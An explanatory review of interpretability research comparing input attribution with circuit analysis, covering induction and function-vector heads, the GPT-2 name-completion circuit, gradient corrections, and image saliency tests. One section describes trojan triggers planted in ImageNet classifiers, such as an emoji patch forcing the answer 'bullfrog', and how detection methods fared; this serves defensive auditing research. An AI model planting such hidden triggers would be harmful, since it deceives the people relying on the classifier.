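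score = p(correct, with the average inserted) − p(correct, without it)

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the original case that induction heads are important for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using ten examples per prompt. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than ablating induction heads. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which induction heads do affect, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement to that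 choice of measure.

Induction heads also matter for some tasks with examples. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating more than three of them left a model unable to detect the target patterns. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. It separates heads that recognise the set of possible labels from heads that choose between the labels, and finds that induction heads are mostly of the first kind. The key example in the verb-or-object task matters for choosing between the labels, since True and False are both possible under either rule.

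The closest task to "add two letters" that has been studied mechanistically is off-by-one addition, with prompts like 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied it in Gemma-2-9B, a model also used in the attribution study. They found six heads that attend from the final equals sign to the answers in earlier examples. With 16 examples, the model was right 86% of the time. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Each head contributes a different part of the rule. For example, one promotes the next number up and another suppresses the number below. In Llama-2-7B, none of the equivalent heads were among the known function-vector heads, so someone checking only the best-known list of important heads would have missed them.

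Ablating several heads together can also make important heads look irrelevant, because their effects can cancel. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found some heads that support the correct answer and others that suppress it. In one setting with Pythia-410M, removing the first group lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the second raised it by 0.29, and removing both hardly changed it. The model was right only 55% of the time on this two-choice task, so it had barely learned the rule.

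These experiments identify heads that carry a rule, but not the example the rule came from. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested Gemma-2-2B, without fine-tuning, on completing patterns of the form ABA or ABB made from arbitrary words. With no examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding a vector extracted from prompts with ten examples raised this to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also disabled the heads that retrieve the answer. The model could thus apply a rule when its prompt contained no examples for an attribution method to score.

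### From one example to the answer

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) comes closest to connecting the two kinds of explanation, because it changes single examples and follows the effect through the model. Its prompts label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for a pleasant experience and "bar" for an unpleasant one. In prompts with six examples, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 2.87. Replacing it with one of the same class changed this margin by only 0.08.

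About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. Around ninety later heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and retrieve the matching labels. In Qwen3-4B, ablating twenty of these later heads together lowered the margin by 0.74, but ablating any one of them lowered it by no more than 0.09. Ablating heads one at a time would therefore miss most of the mechanism.

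The circuit also suggests why removing an example may have little effect. One of the later heads gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, so the share per example fell from 3% to about 2%. If one matching example were removed, the others would probably receive most of its share.

The two methods can also seem to conflict because of where the model stores information. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) found that patching activations at the label positions restored nearly the full effect of the examples, while patching at the input positions restored little. Input attribution might still give an example's input sentence a high score. Both results can be right, because by the middle layers the label's position also holds the class of the sentence before it.

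None of these mechanistic studies used prompts with one decisive example, and most used models without fine-tuning. A direct test could patch activations from one verb-or-object prompt into another that differs only in the label of the key example. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a problem with patching when examples disagree. Patching a head that detects the conflict removes the conflict itself, so the head can be mistaken for one that resolves it. The study instead measures what each head adds directly to the output, but this can miss heads that affect the output through other heads. In Gao and Gao's circuit, the heads that retrieve the labels write little of the answer themselves, and most of the direct contribution comes from heads in the last six layers that read what the others collected.

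## Completing a name in GPT-2: token scores and the attention circuit

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They have published both scores for the words in such sentences and a circuit of attention heads that leads from the names to the answer.

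*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit. The team built their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56 and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names so far, drop any name that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 does roughly this.

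### Scores for the words

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) scored the words of such prompts with several methods and checked how highly each method ranked the correct name. The table gives each method's average of 1 divided by the name's rank, which would be 1 if the method always ranked the correct name first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second.

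| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Erasure (deleting the word) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Input times gradient | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Input times gradient did worse than a random ranking. Its scores can be positive or negative, and the ranking puts negative scores last, so it probably gave "Mary" a negative score in most sentences. An analyst would conclude that the word "Mary" made the answer "Mary" less likely. The erasure results make that conclusion very hard to defend, even though deleting a word differs slightly from setting its embedding to zero, the effect that input times gradient estimates.

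Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI-Logit sums each position's contribution to the logit difference through the attention layers and traces those contributions back to the input words. Its perfect result is less informative than it seems because the benchmark counts only "Mary" as evidence. The model also has to reject "John", which it can do only because "John" appears twice. ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as fixed, so if the second "John" changes where later heads attend, the method doesn't count that effect.

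The role of the second "John" is easier to see when the target is the wrong answer. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) scored how much each word contributed to predicting "John" over "Mary". With AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the network by fixed rules, the first "John" received 43.7% of all positive credit and the second only 2.1%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the same position as the second "John" received 54.5% of the credit for its own prediction. A name in that position therefore normally contributes to its own prediction, and repetition removes nearly all of this effect.

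A variant called CP-LRP, which ignores how words change the attention weights, still gave the second "John" 26.2%. The larger figure fits the idea that much of the suppression works through attention. Chen and colleagues caution that there is no ground truth to check these numbers against. Still, all four methods they compared gave the second "John" less credit than the first, so word scores can show that the repetition matters, but they do not identify the heads that detect it.

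### The circuit, from the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen later component. They held the other attention heads fixed so that the change could not affect them. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition. They worked backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

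| Type | Heads | Where they attend | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | From the word after the first "John" to that "John" | Record which name came before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Signal the repetition |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer later heads away from "John" |
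| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Take over if the Name Movers are missing |

The Name Movers give the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the early representation of a name directly through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers passed the same test when the sign of their output was reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

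The S-Inhibition heads explain why the Name Movers choose "Mary". When Wang and colleagues patched the route from these heads to the Name Movers' queries, which determine where a head attends, attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John". The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The results roughly fit

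logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. GPT-2 therefore relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on what it is.

The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. Here the Induction heads mostly supply a position, instead of copying the next word as they do in key-value recall.

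Chen and colleagues recovered much of this structure without intervening on the model, by tracing credit backwards through it. The S-Inhibition heads always appeared among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the inputs to the keys only about half the time, with a median rank of 10, which fits the patching results. But components in the first layer also received high credit, whether or not a name was repeated. They contribute to every prediction, much as a constant would, so their credit is not very informative about this task. Telling them apart from the heads that matter required the three-name sentences.

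If GPT-2 rules out repeated names, as the circuit implies, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

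### Backup heads and self-repair

Path patching shows that the three Name Movers write more of the answer than any other heads. Yet removing all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Someone who ran only this ablation would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter. Four of the eight Backup Name Movers behave much like Name Movers even in the intact model, while others copy both names or mainly "John". Head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit of the correct name, raised it slightly after the removal.

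As in the OR example, removing one route to the answer reveals little when another remains. When a head is removed, other components can compensate, which is called self-repair. It can be detected by checking whether removing a head changes the output less than the head's direct effect would predict. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison for Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Other components compensated for many heads in the later layers, but only partly, unlike in an OR gate, where compensation is complete. Removing those heads still had a small, noticeable effect.

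Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could lead the network to develop backup parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Self-repair also makes a circuit harder to validate. The 26 heads keep 87% of the full logit difference when average values replace all the other heads, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads does about as well. To distinguish such circuits, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. For the 26-head circuit, removing random sets of heads or all the heads of one type produced small discrepancies. A search for the worst sets found discrepancies of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference, so the circuit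 still leaves out something the model can use.

### Self-repair inside a single head

Similar compensation occurs within a single attention head, where it affects gradients as well as ablations. A head computes a raw attention score for each position, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Lowering one score therefore raises the other weights. If two positions hold similar information, such as the same name, lowering either score barely changes the head's output.

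Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the effect on gradients. Write aⱼ for the raw score of position j, sⱼ for its weight after softmax, and gⱼ for the gradient of the output z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σ over k ≠ j of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When the heavily weighted positions all have similar values of g, the differences in the sum are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Suppose three positions have raw scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the head reads values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. The weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is close to 1. The gradient for the first score is only 0.0017, even though removing the first two positions together would reduce the output to 0.

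The correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three places. It divides the raw attention scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax, which flattens the weights. In the example, the third weight rises to 0.039, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.019, about eleven times larger than without the change. GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Normalisation rescales the activations to a standard size, so it amplifies the other components when one shrinks, which is another source of self-repair.

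The remaining change halves gradients wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the network multiplies 4 × 3 by 5 × 3, the product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product to zero, a change of 180, but input times gradient gives 360 because it counts the input's effect once for each factor.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a circuit-finding benchmark that includes the name task. A method's score is the average faithfulness of the circuits it finds, which range in size from very small to the whole model.

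| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Average of 11 model and task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| With integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| Patching each connection | 2.30 | Not available |

GIM came close to the much slower direct patching on GPT-2. But a score of 2.24 means the circuits favoured the correct name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, because they left out heads that work against that name. The benchmark therefore rewards finding helpful components rather than reproducing the model. On a second measure, which penalises any departure from the full model, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues object that this measure ignores the signs of the scores and so penalises a method for correctly finding harmful components.

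The input attribution tests compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven language models and six datasets, but did not include the name task. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with whitespace and measured the fall in the model's output. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2-1B, the average fall was 69% for GIM, 66% for AttnLRP, 20% for integrated gradients and 18% for input times gradient. GIM was best in most comparisons, but AttnLRP was best in several.

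In the same test, leaving out the softmax correction reduced GIM's score only from 69% to 68%, while leaving out the normalisation change reduced it to 36% and leaving out the multiplication change reduced it to 45%. The other models and datasets mostly showed the same pattern. Although Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, most of GIM's advantage on words seems to come from its other two parts. They did not test the three parts separately for circuits.

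GIM's larger score approximates the effect of changing several attention scores at once, so it is also not always the right one to use. The near-zero gradient is a good estimate of the effect of changing just one.

### The errors a circuit leaves out

Since GPT-2 nearly always gets the name right, a circuit can agree with it almost perfectly without explaining any of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines correct and incorrect answers separately. On 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 884 times, so a circuit that always chose the right name would match it 99.1% of the time.

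They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits found by three automated methods. When averages replaced the removed activations, these circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The results also depended on what replaced the activations, as the figures for the 26-head circuit show.

| Replacement for the removed heads | Faithfulness | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
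|---|---|---|---|
| Average over other prompts | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from one three-name prompt | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to preserve the model's output | 0.91 | About 100% | 10.0% |

The same 26 heads look nearly complete in the first row and seriously incomplete in the second. A faithfulness score depends on the replacement values as well as the circuit, so it means little without them. The 40.6% also doesn't show that the second method explains errors better, because the circuit makes more mistakes of its own under that method and some of them coincide with the model's.

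To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit matched 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind matched at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name until it agreed equally often on correct answers matched 20.4%.

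Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. Replacing what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read for the word "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. When the researchers held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed during this replacement, 68 of those corrections no longer occurred. The object therefore affects how well GPT-2 avoids the repeated name, though no head in the original circuit has the role of reading the object.

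The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap. On difficult science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find a circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections still matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors. Part of this difference arises because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which makes those answers easier to flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared answers of similar confidence, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but the gap on the name task remained for every circuit. However, a circuit for completing Python documentation matched errors slightly more often than correct answers.

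### Several circuits for one sentence

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also describes a search that penalises overlap with circuits it has already found. For the name task, the search found two circuits that always chose the right name when all other connections were set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Across 20 runs of the search, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

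The paper argues that these alternatives differ from backup heads because they are active during normal operation, but this goes further than the evidence. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second intact, yet the remaining network chooses the right name only 46% of the time. The second circuit can therefore do the task alone, but not reliably when the rest of the remaining network is also active. The standard of success also matters. A circuit only had to prefer the right name, and when another search method required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the smallest overlap between any two rose from 6% to 34%.

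An extreme example is a circuit with just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values that head 10.7 reads, and from that head to the output. Surprisingly, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time, even though 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably attends equally to every word, so it suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" once, and "Mary" scores higher. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, and its accuracy is not evidence that the intact model does the same.

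Some of the variety may also come from treating two tasks as one. Searches that excluded all three connections failed on the full set of prompts, but succeeded when limited to sentences with "Mary and John" or to sentences with "John and Mary". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found that in "John and Mary", where the correct name follows "and", the Name Movers use a feature that marks this position. In "Mary and John", that feature would lead them to the wrong name.

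### When the scores and the circuit disagree

Suppose an attribution method gives "Mary" the highest score, but removing the Name Movers hardly changes the answer. Both results can be right, because the backup heads also read "Mary". Replacing "Mary" with another name in the prompt would test the attribution score. Removing the Name Movers and the backup heads together would test whether the backup heads explain why the first ablation had so little effect.

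If an attribution method gives the second "John" almost no credit for the model choosing "Mary" over "John", the method is probably wrong. Reversing the signals that attention heads carry from that word reversed the model's preference, and some attribution methods ignore changes in attention by design.

A high score for "drink" is harder to judge. The object affects some of the model's errors, so a score that someone who trusted the 26-head circuit would dismiss as noise may reflect something the circuit omits, particularly in a sentence that GPT-2 gets wrong. Changing the object and running the model again would show whether the word matters in that sentence.

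A more systematic comparison would compute the word scores for the full model and again with only the circuit intact. If a word mattered in the full model but not in the circuit, and the replacement values had not caused the difference, the circuit would be missing a route from that word to the answer. Matching scores would be weaker evidence, since circuits with very different connections could produce the same scores.

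## Image classifiers: highlighted pixels and the channels that carry the decision

The GPT-2 circuit for completing names consisted of attention heads, but most of the image classifiers below are convolutional networks, whose components are channels. A channel is the grid of numbers that one filter produces, showing where its pattern appears in the image. An attribution map scores pixels instead, and people who see a bright patch on the map usually conclude that the model learned to use whatever is there. Researchers can test that conclusion by planting something in the images, so they know which models had a reason to learn it.

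### A watermark that only some models had reason to use

Attribution maps are known as a debugging tool partly because of a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in horse pictures, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

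They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained the same kind of small convolutional network on three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced version, the logo appeared on half of the images of each animal, and in the third version it appeared on none. The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

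| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row confirms that the confounded models learned the shortcut. They did worst on balanced images, where the watermark misled them about half the time, and somewhat better on images without a watermark.

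Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. They tested integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP, on which AttnLRP is based, divides the credit that reaches each unit among that unit's inputs according to how much they contributed. The measure was

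relative importance = average absolute score in the watermark area / average absolute score in the whole image

A value of 1 means that the area's share of the importance equals its share of the pixels. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it received about 24% of the importance on the map.

The researchers set out rival explanations for a high value, each with a different prediction.

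| Reason for a high score | Where the score should be high |
|---|---|
| The watermark is informative about the class | Mainly in confounded models |
| The model uses it to clean up other pixels | In confounded and balanced models |
| The watermark is new to the model | In models trained without watermarks, on marked images |
| The watermark stands out visually | In every model, on marked images |

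They also allowed for some mixture of these, or none of them. To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a patch of fur has a brightness of 5, with 3 from the fur and 2 from the watermark on top of it. A neighbouring background pixel has a brightness of 2, all from the watermark. A model can subtract 2 from 5 to recover the fur's true value. The background pixel contains no information about cats or dogs, but using it helps the model. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

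The results fitted the last explanation best. Relative importance was about 2 on marked images and about 1 on unmarked ones, for all five methods and all three kinds of training. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, while whether the model's training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. If the values are roughly normally distributed, 3% means that a map from a confounded model gives the watermark more importance than a map from a balanced model about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An analyst could therefore hardly tell from one map whether the model had learned the shortcut. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also gave the watermark more than its share of importance, much as edges survived in some maps when researchers randomised a network's weights.

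This happens partly because integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies by each pixel's brightness. If a watermark raises a pixel from 0.2 to 0.6, this factor triples. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The same watermark then lowers the pixel from 0.8 to 0.4 and halves the factor, although the picture looks identical. The retrained models were about as accurate, but integrated gradients gave the watermark less importance than before in the confounded and balanced models, and Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant did so in all three models. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to edges. In a separate experiment with animals and vehicles, the researchers brightened or darkened whole images. Every method except deconvolution gave more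 importance to the lightness channel of brighter images, whatever the model had learned.

The conclusion that maps mostly reflect the image is well supported for these methods and this network, but not every high score was a mistake. The maps gave watermarks the most importance in models trained without them, and the last row of the first table shows that adding watermarks made these models less accurate. The watermark therefore changed their outputs even though they had never learned anything about it, so a map that highlights it may correctly show its influence but mislead readers about what the model learned. High scores are harder to justify for the balanced models, whose accuracy hardly depended on the watermark, although a model that subtracts the watermark still responds to those pixels. Comparing each score with the change in that model's output when the watermark is added would separate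 these cases better than comparing it with the training data.

Hinns and Martens (2025) had a more encouraging result in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They put watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and trained models to distinguish zebras from horses, varying how many of the training images were marked. They then used a segmentation model to divide each picture into named parts, such as "mane" and "hooves", and averaged the attribution scores for each part over many pictures. The watermark's average score tracked how common the watermark was in the training data. In one setting it was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane.

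The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues also found slightly higher scores in confounded models than in balanced ones, and the difference was highly significant over 1,440 test images. Averaging can reveal a difference that is invisible in a single map. The order of operations also matters. Hinns and Martens averaged the signed scores within a part before taking the absolute value, so noise of opposite signs cancelled, whereas Clark and colleagues took absolute values first. Scores of 1 and −1 average to 0 in the first procedure and 1 in the second. An average is still hard to interpret without a second model for comparison, because its size also depends on the attribution method and the images.

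### Triggers planted in a classifier

Before the watermark study, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, had tested attribution on a stronger kind of planted cause. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appeared. Such a planted behaviour is called a trojan. There were 12 of them:

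- Four were small patches. A smiley emoji, for example, turned any image into a "bullfrog".
- Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork in the picture made the model more likely to answer "cicada".

The patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, while the objects worked 31% to 43% of the time. The classifier lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on normal images.

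The attribution test used only the patches, since their location was known. Casper and colleagues gave 16 methods images that already contained the trigger. This made the test generous, because someone looking for an unknown fault would not usually have such images. They then correlated each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Plain saliency, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods did modestly better on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently, in both a ResNet50 and a VGG19. Occlusion has an advantage because covering a patch that controls the answer changes the output a lot.

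A map that marks only the smiley's eyes could alert a person to the trigger, but its correlation would be low because it leaves most of the patch dark. The test is therefore good evidence that the maps do not outline triggers, but weaker evidence that they would not help someone find one.

The main part of the study tested methods that synthesise a new image or patch to make the model give a chosen answer, rather than explaining a given image. A person then tries to name what the result resembles. A great advantage of these methods is that nobody needs an example of the trigger in advance. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own by showing the synthesised pictures to 100 people per method, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The most successful methods altered the inner workings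 of an image generator, which keeps the patches closer to recognisable objects than free optimisation of the pixels does. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

The two results can't be compared directly, since one test measured correlations with a mask and the other measured people's answers, but they do show that synthesis can find a trigger with less information. They also give reason for caution in mechanistic work, because people did worse with images synthesised for ten internal neurons strongly linked to the wrong answer than with images synthesised for the answer itself. Several neurons together probably detect a trigger, and each of them also responds to other things.

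The following year, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) also asked entrants to find four secret object triggers, which turned out to be a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four. One of them, an improved version of the generator method, also set a new record on the original 12.

The other successful entry, TextCAVs, looked inside the network. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the classifier's activations. The dot product of that direction with the gradient of the class score then estimates how much more of the concept would raise the score:

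sensitivity to a concept = concept direction · gradient of the class score

The entry listed the words to which the trojaned model was much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet model. The generator entry also compared the trojaned model with a clean one. This comparison removes associations that any classifier would have, but it requires a clean model, which an auditor of a real system may not have. Style triggers were still hard to find. A planted trojan is probably easier to find than a natural fault because the model learns it so strongly.

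### Insertion and deletion scores

Without a planted cause, researchers often judge a map by editing the image and rerunning the model. They rank the pixels by score and replace a fraction q of them with a neutral value such as black. If p is the model's probability for its original answer, then

insertion score = average over q of p(image with the lowest-ranked fraction q replaced)

deletion score = average over q of p(image with the highest-ranked fraction q replaced)

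A good map should have a high insertion score, because a few top pixels are enough to restore the model's answer, and a low deletion score, because removing those pixels is enough to lose it. For example, if the probability of that answer is 0.6 with the top 10% of pixels visible, 0.8 with half visible and 0.9 with 90% visible, the insertion score is the average of the three, 0.77.

Both scores measure real effects on the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that these effects don't establish that a map explains the original decision, although people often take them as evidence that it does. A partly blacked-out image can produce the right answer through channels that had little to do with the answer on the full image, which the paper calls pathway rerouting.

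To demonstrate it, they built maps by optimising the insertion score directly. For each map, they optimised five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, to make the model's score for its original answer as high as possible. Each mask must lie inside the next larger one, so their average gives a single ranking of the pixels. The maps look like scattered fragments, but their insertion scores are far higher than those of any established method.

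### Removing the channels behind the original answer

The test for rerouting starts with the complete image and the last block of convolutional channels. Zhang and McMillan set each channel to zero in turn, find the one whose removal lowers the probability of the original answer most, and leave it at zero. They repeat this until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. The channels they have removed by then are the ones that supported the answer on that image. Finally, they compute the insertion score again with these channels held at zero:

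ρ = insertion score without the supporting channels / ordinary insertion score

If a map's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, its ρ is about 0.38. A ρ near 1 means that the map's score hardly depends on those channels. The complete image is a useful comparison because the stopping rule ensures that it keeps at most half of its probability.

The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet pictures, with the VGG16 figure before the ResNet50 figure. Grad-CAM represents the established methods. The last column comes from a separate test on an all-black image.

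| Map | Insertion score | ρ | Black images given the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.388 / 0.433 | Not tested |
| Optimised, no constraint | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.793 / 0.822 | 94.7% / 97.1% |
| Optimised, value matching | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.360 / 0.422 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Optimised, looser constraint | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.423 / 0.458 | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The unconstrained map kept about 79% to 82% of its insertion score without the supporting channels, while the other methods in the main comparison kept 36% to 46%. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 had almost no effect on any method (ρ was about 0.99 to 1.00), so the drop depends on which channels are removed. The unconstrained map's pixels therefore drove the output, but largely through channels other than those that supported the original answer.

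The black-image test suggests how this is possible. Zhang and McMillan used the optimiser to search for masks that would turn a black picture into each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. The replacement value was not black, so a mask could draw a pattern by replacing only some pixels. The unconstrained optimiser found patterns that produced nearly every class. On a photograph of a dog, it can presumably add evidence for "dog" through the shape of the mask as well as by revealing the dog.

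Tests of the output alone can give some sign of the problem, so the claim that they cannot detect it is slightly overstated. On ImageNet, the unconstrained map had the worst deletion score of all the methods, 0.185 on VGG16 compared with at most 0.130 for the rest. Checking both scores would have given a reason for suspicion but not an explanation, which the channel test provides.

### The fix and what it costs

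The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, changes how the optimiser builds its masks without changing the classifier. On each backward pass, it compares every internal activation with its value on the original image and blocks any update that would move the activation further from that value. If a unit's activation was originally 2 and is now 3, the optimiser can lower it but not raise it. This strict version is called value matching. The looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original image.

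Both versions bring ρ down to the range of established methods and nearly eliminate the black-image effect. However, value matching lowers the insertion score by about 30%, and the looser version lowers it by 22% to 26%. It is unclear how much of this is a real loss, since some of the original score came from the rerouting. On ImageNet, the scores are still higher than those of the established methods for both networks in the table. On a collection of bird photographs, value matching scored slightly below Grad-CAM with VGG16 (0.724 against 0.728). Computing a map on VGG16 takes 1.58 seconds, compared with 6.34 seconds for a popular method that covers random parts of the image.

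A map with a low ρ can still be wrong. One intermediate version of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ρ of 0.42 on VGG16 but still turned black images into 95% of the requested classes. Looking at activations alone can mislead in the other direction. On VGG16, the activations along the insertion steps resembled the original ones less for integrated gradients (a cosine similarity of 0.26) than for the unconstrained map (0.34), because the integrated gradients images had lost the evidence. Integrated gradients had a very low insertion score and gained nothing from an alternative route.

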